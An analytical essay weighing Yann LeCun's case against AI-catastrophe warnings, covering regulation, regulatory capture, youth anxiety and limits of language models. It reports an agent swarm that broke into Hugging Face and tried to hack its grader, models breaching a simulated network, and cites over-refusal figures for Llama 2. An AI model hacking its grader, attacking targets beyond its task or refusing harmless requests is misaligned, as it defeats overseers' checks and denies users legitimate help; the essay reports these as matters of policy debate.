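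The distinction works well when the danger begins once customers have the product, but less well for AI agents, which can do damage before anyone sells them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, so a law that covered only finished products would not have applied to them.

The clearest attempt to regulate AI development out of fear of catastrophe was California's Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. In its final form, it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage, including harms caused by people misusing a model or by a model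 acting with little human supervision. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and Hinton and Bengio supported it.

LeCun said that the bill regulated research and rested on an illusion about existential risk. He expected it to stop companies from releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because none would accept liability for what strangers did with them. He thought Meta, his employer at the time, would survive, but start-ups and universities would lose the models they build on.

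He had a point, though he overstated it. Hardly any university can spend $100 million on a model, so the bill would not have affected most research. Wiener also amended it so that the duty to shut a model down applied only to copies under the developer's control. But the duty of care still covered versions that other people had cheaply modified. A company that cannot recall a model has to be confident that it is safe before releasing it, so some companies might have stopped releasing their best models.

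Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out the largest models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people were using a model in a risky setting. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It does not require anyone to get permission to do research. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems that people build solely for scientific research, which is consistent with LeCun's principle.

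American federal policy became stricter in June 2026. President Trump issued an executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and that disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

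Fear of misalignment does not explain these measures well. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The ban might keep a hacking tool from a hostile government, but it would not stop a model from pursuing aims its American owners never intended. Anthropic had limited Mythos's release earlier in the year because of the threat to cybersecurity, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. In September Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as the work of "very negative forces", according to The Korea Times' *Seoul must weigh in on AI risks* (2026).

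LeCun could still argue that talk of danger made the ban more likely. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports that critics accused the company of helping to trigger the ban with its own warnings. The Financial Times analyzed statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and their heads, and found that five in every thousand of Anthropic's words in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 in every thousand of OpenAI's. If the critics are right, the warnings helped deprive users of two very capable models for almost three weeks. But the count shows only that Anthropic discusses these subjects more than OpenAI does. Officials who knew what Mythos could do to a computer network had reason to worry regardless of what Anthropic said.

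None of this has visibly slowed AI. Amodei, who would like AI to slow down, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer. He attributed this mainly to AI now helping to build its successors. Nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without the restrictions, but any loss so far must be small compared with the acceleration.

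The stronger case for LeCun's worry concerns laws that do not exist yet. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and speed limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. Such a speed limit would restrict research itself, and fear of losing control is one of the main reasons for it. How much it would slow progress depends on how strict it was. As an experiment, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later ones. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants AI development to stop, considers this absurdly weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to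 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

### Whether the warnings serve a few companies

LeCun made his case for open models to the Korean broadcaster SBS while he was still at Meta. He predicted that people would soon ask AI assistants their questions instead of visiting websites. If two or three American companies and a handful of Chinese ones made all the assistants, he said, those companies would shape what everyone else learned, which would harm democracy and smaller languages and cultures. He regretted that American companies were keeping their models closed and that the best open ones were all Chinese.

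He is now working on an alternative as chief science adviser to Project Tapestry, which aims to build a large model by federated learning, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), a report on his visit to Seoul that October. In federated learning, a model learns from data that stay with the countries or companies that own them. A Korean manufacturer, for example, could help train a shared model without handing its factory records to anyone.

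LeCun's argument about regulatory capture, pieced together from his interviews and posts, runs as follows:

1. The heads of closed AI companies, Amodei above all, exaggerate the dangers of AI.
2. Frightened governments respond by banning open-weight models or burdening them with rules that few developers can meet.
3. A few closed companies then control AI and, through it, much of what people know.
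4. That control does more harm than the rules prevent.
5. Amodei wants this control, which is why he exaggerates.

LeCun put the fifth point most bluntly in a post on 22 November 2026, which NDTV reproduces in *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*. He wrote that Amodei had been hyping the dangers of AI ever since GPT-2, a 2019 language model, so that open models would become illegal and Amodei would stay in control. He called this "a new form of medieval obscurantism" and compared it to the Ottoman Empire's ban on printing in Arabic, which he said kept knowledge from ordinary people so that the authorities could control doctrine.

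The history is disputed. NDTV points out that a press in Aleppo was printing Arabic in 1706 and that some historians doubt the accounts of earlier bans. But Kuru (2026), in *The Ottoman Printing Press Debate*, defends the older view that an alliance of religious scholars and the state delayed the press for three centuries. Even if Kuru is right, the comparison shows only that rulers sometimes suppress a technology to protect their power. It cannot establish whether Amodei is doing the same, or whether an AI model that can break into computer networks is like a book in the ways that matter here.

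#### Amodei's reasons

Amodei had published his call for a slowdown on 12 September, giving two reasons. The first is that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second is the break-in at Hugging Face. He writes that a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that graded it, and that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

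He says he did not support the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones, so the extra time would have been of little use. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

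Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei wants companies to keep training models and mentions that people have accused him of seeking regulatory capture.

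#### How well the charge holds up

LeCun's weakest premise is about motive, and he has not explained Amodei's motive consistently. The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split* quotes an earlier post in which he offered a choice between dishonesty and a "huge superiority complex". In October 2026 he told Forlini that Amodei was deluded, and in November he wrote that Amodei was hyping the dangers to stay in control. Amodei must believe his own warnings if he is deluded, but not if he is scheming. People can mix sincere belief with self-interest, and Lee Kwang-hyung, a former president of the Korean university KAIST, suspects such a mixture. In *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI*, Lee observes that rules which raise barriers before latecomers catch up naturally favour the companies in front.

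LeCun would do better to drop the premise that the warnings are insincere, because the rest of the argument does not need it. A bad law would entrench the leading companies just as firmly if the warning that led to it were sincere.

The dispute over open-weight models in the summer of 2026 tests whether warnings produce such laws. It began with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered acting against open models, with options including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of "distillation" (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies favoured closer scrutiny of open models. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, warned of regulatory capture.

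The alliance broke down that same week, when 77 organisations signed a letter defending open-weight models, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only leading laboratory that declined to sign. On 27 July, Amodei replied in a post published by Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban and did not consider bans on Chinese models useful. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

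That does not fully answer LeCun's complaint. If Amodei thinks that only harmless models should be open, and the most useful models can also hack, the most useful models will stay closed even without a ban. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei also supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and measures against distillation. These would hurt the makers of the strongest open models. His slowdown is meant to preserve the leading companies' commercial advantage. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public when he proposed it, and The Business Times adds that competition authorities might object if rivals agreed on a common pace.

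But the pressure for restrictions that July came mainly from commercial rivalry with China and accusations of theft, and people can worry about those without believing that AI could cause extinction. The letter also shows that most of the large companies wanted fewer rules. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta had also opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic eventually said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. If warning of catastrophe were a good way for leading companies to win protection, more of them would be asking for it.

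A motive is a reason to trust a person's word less, so LeCun's advice not to rely on chief executives is sensible, but it does not show that a claim is false. A surgeon earns money from an operation that the patient may really need. The remedy is to ask people who have less to gain. Hinton left Google in 2023, and Ma pictures him at the Capitol in September 2026 after he briefed senators on the danger. Bengio is a professor. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked for OpenAI and then Anthropic, gave up his career in the industry that month and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) also mentions a petition in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help pace the automation of AI research. Many of those employees presumably own shares that a slowdown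 could make less valuable.

LeCun has interests at stake too. His company competes with the makers of LLMs, and in *The entire industry is digging the same trench* (Knees and Holtermann, 2026), he accuses Amodei of regulatory interference while arguing that LLMs are a dead end. He also advises a project that restrictions on open models would hurt. Both men's arguments should be checked for this reason, but having a stake doesn't make either of them wrong.

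The most serious difficulty for LeCun's fourth premise is that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. When Amodei testified to the Senate in July 2023, he contrasted this with a closed service, whose operator can watch for misuse, cut off a user or change what the model will do. According to NDTV, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by Bengio, lists open weights as helping research and competition and letting people adapt models and run them on their own machines. LeCun would recognise these benefits, but open weights also make safeguards easier for users to remove and misuse harder for authorities to trace.

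The same report found that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests. This gives LeCun some support, since it suggests that developers are still competing and that keeping a model closed delays others by only a few months. It also gives his opponents some support, since it means that a dangerous ability in a closed model will soon be available to anyone, and the months before then matter if defenders can use them to repair vulnerable software. In 2023 LeCun granted that open technology would reach Russia, China and North Korea and that this was dangerous, but he thought it was better to give everyone access, as with the internet. Universal access lets more people build defences, but that helps little against an attack that is far easier to carry out than to stop.

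### Frightened teenagers and a worried public

LeCun also blames the warnings for making people ill. Before his claim about depressed high school students, he made a similar one while at Meta. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* reports that he accused "apocalyptic cults" of making people feel helpless. He accepted that fear can move people to look for solutions but thought these prophecies made them give up. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, said he sometimes heard from people who had stopped saving for retirement because they expected AI to kill them within 10 to 20 years. He had also heard from people who had stopped because they expected AI to make everyone rich.

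Some of this suffering is certainly real. The two men were responding to messages from an online forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. Members described months of grief and trouble eating and sleeping. Forlini also mentions a Financial Times report that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared that their work could cause serious harm. But these are campaigners and specialists who think about catastrophe every day, and their experience is little evidence of how many schoolchildren feel the same distress.

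There is little evidence on how these warnings affect schoolchildren. Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, found no research even on how warnings about jobs affect high school students. The closest evidence was a Gallup poll of Americans aged 14 to 29, in which 31% said they were anxious or angry about AI, up from 22% a year earlier. The poll does not show that they were depressed, or that warnings of extinction caused their anxiety or anger.

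Research on older dangers makes LeCun's claim more plausible. In *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders among young adults* (2004), Poikolainen and colleagues followed Finnish adolescents for five years and found more mental illness among those who had often been afraid of nuclear war. But anxious teenagers may be quicker to worry about war, so the fear may have been partly a symptom. Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Climate anxiety in children and young people*, surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and more than 45% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives. Those who thought their governments were failing to act tended to be more distressed. If the same holds for AI, visible efforts to reduce the danger might comfort young people more than a scientist's assurance that the danger is imaginary.

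LeCun tends to mention unemployment and extinction together, but the two fears may affect people differently. A student who expects software to take her first job may choose another career, while one who expects to die before 30 may see no point in choosing any. Fear about jobs is much better documented among young people. In the Harvard Youth Poll of late 2025, 59% of Americans aged 18 to 29 saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. Angelo attributes the anger in the Gallup poll partly to warnings about entry-level work, such as Amodei's prediction that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

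Angelo also gives figures that support LeCun on this point. About 77% of the class of 2025 found work within three months of graduating, up from 63% a year earlier, and unemployment among Americans aged 20 to 24 fell from 9.2% in September 2025 to 6.4% in March 2026. A teenager who gave up on university that spring because she expected no jobs for graduates was acting on a prediction that had not come true. These figures don't bear on whether AI could escape human control.

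Among adults, fear of extinction is now widespread but perhaps not deep. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 2026). But extinction was the weakest theme in Trippenbach and colleagues' test of messages. People can tell a pollster that extinction worries them even if they rarely think about it. The theme did better with adults under 25, which gives some support to LeCun's concern about the young.

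In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Such opposition could eventually hold back the progress that LeCun wants, if voters reject data centres or elect legislators who restrict research. But people can want a slower pace because they worry about their jobs, their children or their electricity bills, and the poll does not show how much less opposition there would be if nobody talked about extinction.

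Even if the warnings were proven to distress teenagers, that would not settle whether people should stop giving them. If LeCun is right about the risk, the distress is needless and those who spread it are doing harm. If Hinton is right, the distress comes with telling people the truth, as it does when a doctor gives a serious diagnosis, and the sensible response is to tell them carefully and say what they can do about the risk.

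### Tools withdrawn and effort spent

LeCun's favourite example of fear destroying a useful tool is Galactica. Meta trained this LLM on 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other texts, and released it in November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Scientists could ask it to summarise research, write encyclopedia articles or solve equations. Meta took the public demo down after three days. LeCun complained at the time that people could no longer have fun by casually misusing it. A year later he wrote that Galactica would have helped scientists, but that a Twitter mob had killed it by claiming its errors would destroy scientific publishing.

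The critics remember Galactica as a product that did not do what Meta had promised. In *Why Meta's latest large language model survived only three days online*, an article for MIT Technology Review, Heaven (2022) describes how Galactica invented papers, attributed some to real scientists and produced an article on the history of bears in space. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, asked it about subjects he knew and found answers that were wrong or biased but sounded authoritative. This is a serious fault in a tool for scientists, since a reader who has to check every sentence may save no time.

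LeCun is right that ChatGPT also made things up and became a huge success, so the reaction to Galactica may well have been excessive. But the episode is poor evidence that fear of catastrophe slows useful progress. The critics were worried about false science, which is a present harm, and hardly anyone suggested that Galactica might escape human control. The government did not intervene either. Meta withdrew the demonstration on its own, left the model available for researchers to download, and released a more influential model, LLaMA, three months later.

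A larger loss could come from talented people spending their careers on safety instead of on more capable AI, but safety is still a small share of AI research. Silva and Oduro's figure of 6.4% for 2025 followed a steep rise, and safety made up about 3% of all the papers they examined from 2020 to 2025. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, which counted a wider range of publications, put safety at about 2% of AI research between 2017 and 2022.

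Papers are an imperfect measure, because the leading companies publish only part of their work and computing power now matters as much as people. The outcome of the best-known promise of computing power for safety work suggests that safety seldom gets priority when resources are short. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would give a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. In May 2024, after OpenAI had dissolved the team, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount.

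*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces many disputes over resources to disagreement about how likely AI is to get out of control. But even someone who thinks there is no chance of that need not consider safety research wasted if it has other uses.

Research motivated by concern about AI safety often produces useful progress. The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Christiano, Leike, Amodei and colleagues, several of whom worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, developed the modern version in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). They wanted a way to give a machine goals that nobody could write down as a formula. In one experiment, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human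 judgements about which of two short clips looked more like a backflip.

The method later made LLMs far more useful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) applied it to GPT-3, an OpenAI model that was good at continuing a text but bad at doing what people asked. Human judges preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT used the same approach. LeCun told his audience in Seoul that developers can fine-tune an LLM not to give dangerous answers. He was relying on a technique that owes much to people who feared what such systems might do.

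LeCun can reply that getting a machine to follow instructions is ordinary engineering and that someone would have done it without any thought of extinction. That is probably true, though it might have taken longer. Some safety researchers have the opposite complaint to LeCun's, that safety research has caused too much progress. They think human feedback sped up the race to build powerful AI by making LLMs profitable. Christiano has written a long reply to that criticism.

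Safety training can also make a model less useful. In *XSTest*, Röttger and colleagues (2023) asked several LLMs 250 harmless questions, including how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Meta's Llama 2, running with Meta's recommended instructions, refused more than a third of them outright. Crude training against misuse caused these refusals, and developers can reduce them by teaching a model to tell dangerous requests from those that only sound dangerous.

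## How close AI is to being dangerous

LeCun often argues that it is too early to worry. Today's leading AI systems are LLMs, he says, and LLMs cannot become as intelligent as people, so an AI that could threaten humanity is a long way off. The argument holds only if an AI would need something like human intelligence to threaten humanity, and if no other kind of AI will reach that level soon.

The best-known version of this argument comes from Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep learning team. In 2015 he said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Nobody lives on Mars, so overcrowding there might not be a problem for centuries.

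Russell answered Ng's comparison with overcrowding on Mars in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He thought a better comparison was a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there. Overcrowding on Mars is a remote possibility that nobody is working towards, whereas companies are trying to build human-level AI. He added that the right time to start worrying depends on how long a solution takes as well as how far off the danger is. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would say it was too soon to worry.

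The asteroid analogy doesn't address another point in Ng's comparison. Astronomers would know the asteroid's size and path, but nobody in 2015 knew what a powerful AI would look like, so early safety work might have addressed the wrong problem. Amodei gave much the same reason for not supporting a pause in 2023. This argument gets weaker as AI systems get closer to being dangerous, but LeCun denies that LLMs are getting closer.

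### LeCun's case against large language models

In Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), a record of a conversation that July, LeCun says LLMs are useful and a dead end only as a route to human-level AI. He names four abilities they lack, or have less of than he would like: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning.

LeCun's complaint about reasoning starts from how LLMs write. An LLM produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and runs through the same fixed number of layers for each. If someone asks for a yes or a no, the model therefore can't put more work into a hard question than into an easy one, whereas a person would think longer about the hard one. LeCun believes that an intelligent system has to search, by proposing possible answers, checking how good each one is and continuing until it finds one that is good enough.

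Planning is a search through possible actions, and it requires a world model. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun defines a world model as a system that predicts the state of the world at time *t* + 1 from its state at time *t* and an imagined action. A system with a world model can predict the results of a series of actions before taking any of them. In *Yann LeCun*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he gave the example of driving beside a cliff. A person knows in advance that turning the wheel towards the edge will send the car over, but a machine that learns purely by trial and error would have to drive off the cliff thousands of times to learn this.

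LeCun doubts that a machine can get a good world model from text. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he puts the public text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly what reaches a child's visual cortex in four years. In his lectures he gets the child's figure by assuming 16,000 waking hours and about two megabytes a second through the optic nerves:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

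A person would need many thousands of years to read the text used to train an LLM, but a four-year-old has taken in as much data just by looking around. The child has also seen how objects fall, roll and break, which people seldom describe in writing.

LeCun's comparison between the bytes a child sees and the bytes of text used to train a language model is weaker than it looks. What a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, while text already condenses what people know. Children who are blind from birth also take in far fewer bytes, yet grow up to be as intelligent as others. They still touch, hear and move about, so LeCun is probably right that people learn a great deal from something other than language. But we can't tell from the byte count how much of that a machine would need.

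Another reason LeCun thinks language methods will not work for the physical world is that video is harder to predict than text. Given the sentence "the cat is chasing the ... in the kitchen", a model can assign a probability to every word in a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. It cannot do this for every possible next frame of a video, because there are too many and most of the detail is unpredictable. Developers have tried cutting video into small pieces and treating them like words, but LeCun says this works poorly. His own systems instead predict an abstract summary that omits the unpredictable details.

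In a lecture in March 2023, LeCun also argued that errors accumulate as a language model generates an answer. If each token has a probability *e* of making the answer irretrievably wrong, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens almost never. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that a model cannot notice a mistake and go back.

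Hinton disagrees with LeCun about what LLMs have already learned. He holds that they understand language rather than merely repeat it, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*. Adam Brown, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made a related argument in a debate with LeCun, The Decoder reports. Brown said that predicting the next token is a simple rule, but that at a very large scale it produces complexity that people recognise as understanding.

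### Which limits remain

LLMs have improved most at reasoning. They still do a fixed amount of computation per token, but since late 2024 developers have trained models to write out thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so a hard question now gets more computation than an easy one. In the same month that LeCun listed reasoning among the missing abilities, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students.

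By late 2026 AI was solving problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Later that month OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Outside experts Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) examined the proof and accepted it in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November. These proofs run to many thousands of tokens, so the models that wrote them must be catching many of their own errors.

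In Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (February 2026), LeCun called LLMs "mostly information retrieval systems" but made an exception for writing code and perhaps for some mathematics, where reasoning consists of manipulating symbols. He has a point, because a computer can check a proof or run a program, so developers can let a model make many attempts and reward those that succeed. That is much harder to do for a diplomatic negotiation. But a model that produces a new proof cannot have retrieved it.

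It is also unclear what counts as an LLM. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun says that systems which generate many candidate answers and pick the best are no longer pure LLMs, and he calls this method a very primitive form of search. If the leading models of 2026 count as LLMs, he was wrong about how well LLMs could reason. If they don't, he may still be right about pure LLMs, but we can learn little from their limits about the systems people are worried about.

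Planning has improved too, though less evenly. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. These tasks require an agent to break the work into steps and change course when a step fails. But the agents still failed at more than half of them. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes LeCun saying in April that almost no agents can foresee what their actions will do.

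Persistent memory is only partly solved. An agent can save notes to a file and read them the next day, and many chatbots keep a record of their users' preferences. But a model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so it doesn't get better at a job through practice. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026) reports that Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's work on its Gemini models, thinks the ability to learn from experience is still missing, although he would probably have called today's models general AI if he had seen them seven years earlier.

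LeCun's strongest remaining arguments are that machines handle the physical world poorly and that people need far fewer examples to learn something new. He likes to say that a cat handles the physical world better than any machine. He often points out that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while no car can teach itself to drive in that time, even though companies have millions of hours of driving data. In February 2026 he went further and said that "we don't even have self-driving cars". That was too strong, since Waymo, a sister company of Google, was already carrying paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. By July he was saying that there were no domestic robots and no level-five cars, which can drive anywhere a person can.

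The teenager has an advantage because she has watched things move for 17 years before her first lesson. LeCun agrees, and wants machines to get their background knowledge in a similar way. While he was at Meta, his colleagues tried this with a world model called V-JEPA 2 (Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reproduces the summary). They trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of video of robots. It could then plan the movements of a robot arm. A million hours is about ten times as long as a 17-year-old has been awake, so the machine still learned less efficiently than she does. But the result suggests that the gap LeCun relies on may close, and that his own method may help to close it.

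### How his forecasts have fared

LeCun made his worst forecast in January 2022, when he told Fridman that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. His reason was that no text explains this. OpenAI's models answered such questions correctly the following year. Either the training text did contain this information, or the models inferred it from what was there.

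In December 2023 LeCun complained that an LLM that has learned that A is B does not know that B is A, according to OODA Loop's *Meta’s AI chief doesn’t think AI super intelligence is coming anytime soon* (2023). *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) partly supports this. It reports that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Models struggled to recall a fact in the opposite direction from the one they had learned, but they could reverse it when it was in the prompt, so they did not lack the logic.

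On the same occasion he said that society would probably get "cat-level" or "dog-level" AI years before human-level AI. That order implies that a machine has to master what animals can do before it can master what people can do, which has turned out to be false for mathematics and programming. By the end of 2026, LeCun could still say that AI was less capable than a cat in a kitchen, but it had proved theorems that no person could prove.

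Some of LeCun's other forecasts are not yet due. In the March 2023 lecture, he said that nobody in their right mind would be using models that write one token after another in five years' time. That forecast runs until March 2028, but so far the use of these models has grown enormously. French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs* reports his prediction that the industry will recognise the shift away from LLMs by early 2027. Amodei has predicted AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center", and French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that LeCun said in mid-2026 that this would not happen in 2027. The October proofs make LeCun's forecast look more likely to be wrong than it did in the summer, though AI that fits Amodei's description would presumably have to do more than mathematics.

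LeCun also correctly argued for years that machines would learn best by predicting missing parts of their data, without people labelling everything, and LLMs learn this way. He told Manyika that he had expected the method to succeed first with video and was surprised by how well it worked for text. Since then, his claims about the limits of robots have been more reliable than his claims about the limits of language models, and his argument that worry is premature depends on both.

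### Danger without human-like intelligence

A system can be dangerous without being good at everything. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that these two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The test favoured the models in some ways, since their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. But the network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. The median cost of success for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

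Neither model needs to be able to load a dishwasher to do this. Computer networks consist of symbols, and LeCun accepts that LLMs do more than retrieve when they work with symbols. His exceptions therefore cover some of the abilities that worry safety researchers most.

Another case is biology, where *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) presents difficult questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists scored 22% on questions chosen to match their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. Answering questions is much easier than growing a virus, which takes equipment, materials and practical skill. But a malicious person with a laboratory may lack only the advice. The limits of the AI's understanding matter less here because a person can make up for them.

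LeCun could reply that hacking and bad advice are ordinary dangers, far short of extinction. That distinction is reasonable, and his point about robots strengthens it. An AI that wiped out humanity would also lose the people who run its power stations and make its chips, so it could not last without capable robots. This dependence on people gives some protection against an AI that plans ahead and aims to replace them, but less against one that does not foresee the consequences of its actions, or against a person who uses an AI to spread a disease. A lack of robots also would not stop an AI from paying people to do physical work or deceiving them into doing it.

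LeCun's criticism of LLMs is also a reason to worry about them. At Brown he said that acting without being able to predict the consequences is a bad way to act and "might be dangerous". If so, companies are giving more and more independence to systems that he considers unsafe because they lack this ability.

AI may also be speeding up the development of better AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, examined internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

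LeCun thinks human-level AI needs new ideas, and faster work on well-specified tasks may not supply them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested two models by asking them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. So AI was not yet replacing the inventive part of research in these tests. But researchers who can run experiments much faster may find the missing ideas sooner, even if every idea is their own.

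### How far off LeCun thinks it is

LeCun told Manyika that he has no doubt machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain. In ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026), he says that superintelligence will certainly come, "but not through LLMs".

LeCun's estimates of when machines will match human intelligence have changed over time. In 2017, and again in late 2023, he thought that machines with human-like intelligence or common sense were decades away. In July 2025 he said that machines might match or surpass people in nearly all domains "possibly within the next decade". Five years was the least time he could imagine for being on a good path to human-level AI, and he thought it would probably take more than ten, though people sometimes shorten his remarks that day to a forecast of five to ten years. In February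 2026 an interviewer asked whether the smartest mind humanity has ever known would arrive in our lifetime. LeCun, who was 65, answered, "Maybe in the lifetime of some people here, possibly not in mine." In April he said that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path.

LeCun's answers conflict less than they seem to, because he was answering different questions and hedged each time. A 65-year-old who expects something in 15 or 25 years can honestly say that he may not live to see it. But his estimates vary widely, and at the early end human-level AI may arrive within ten years, so Russell's question about how long a solution would take is fully relevant. Even a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2035 would be a good reason to start working on a solution now.

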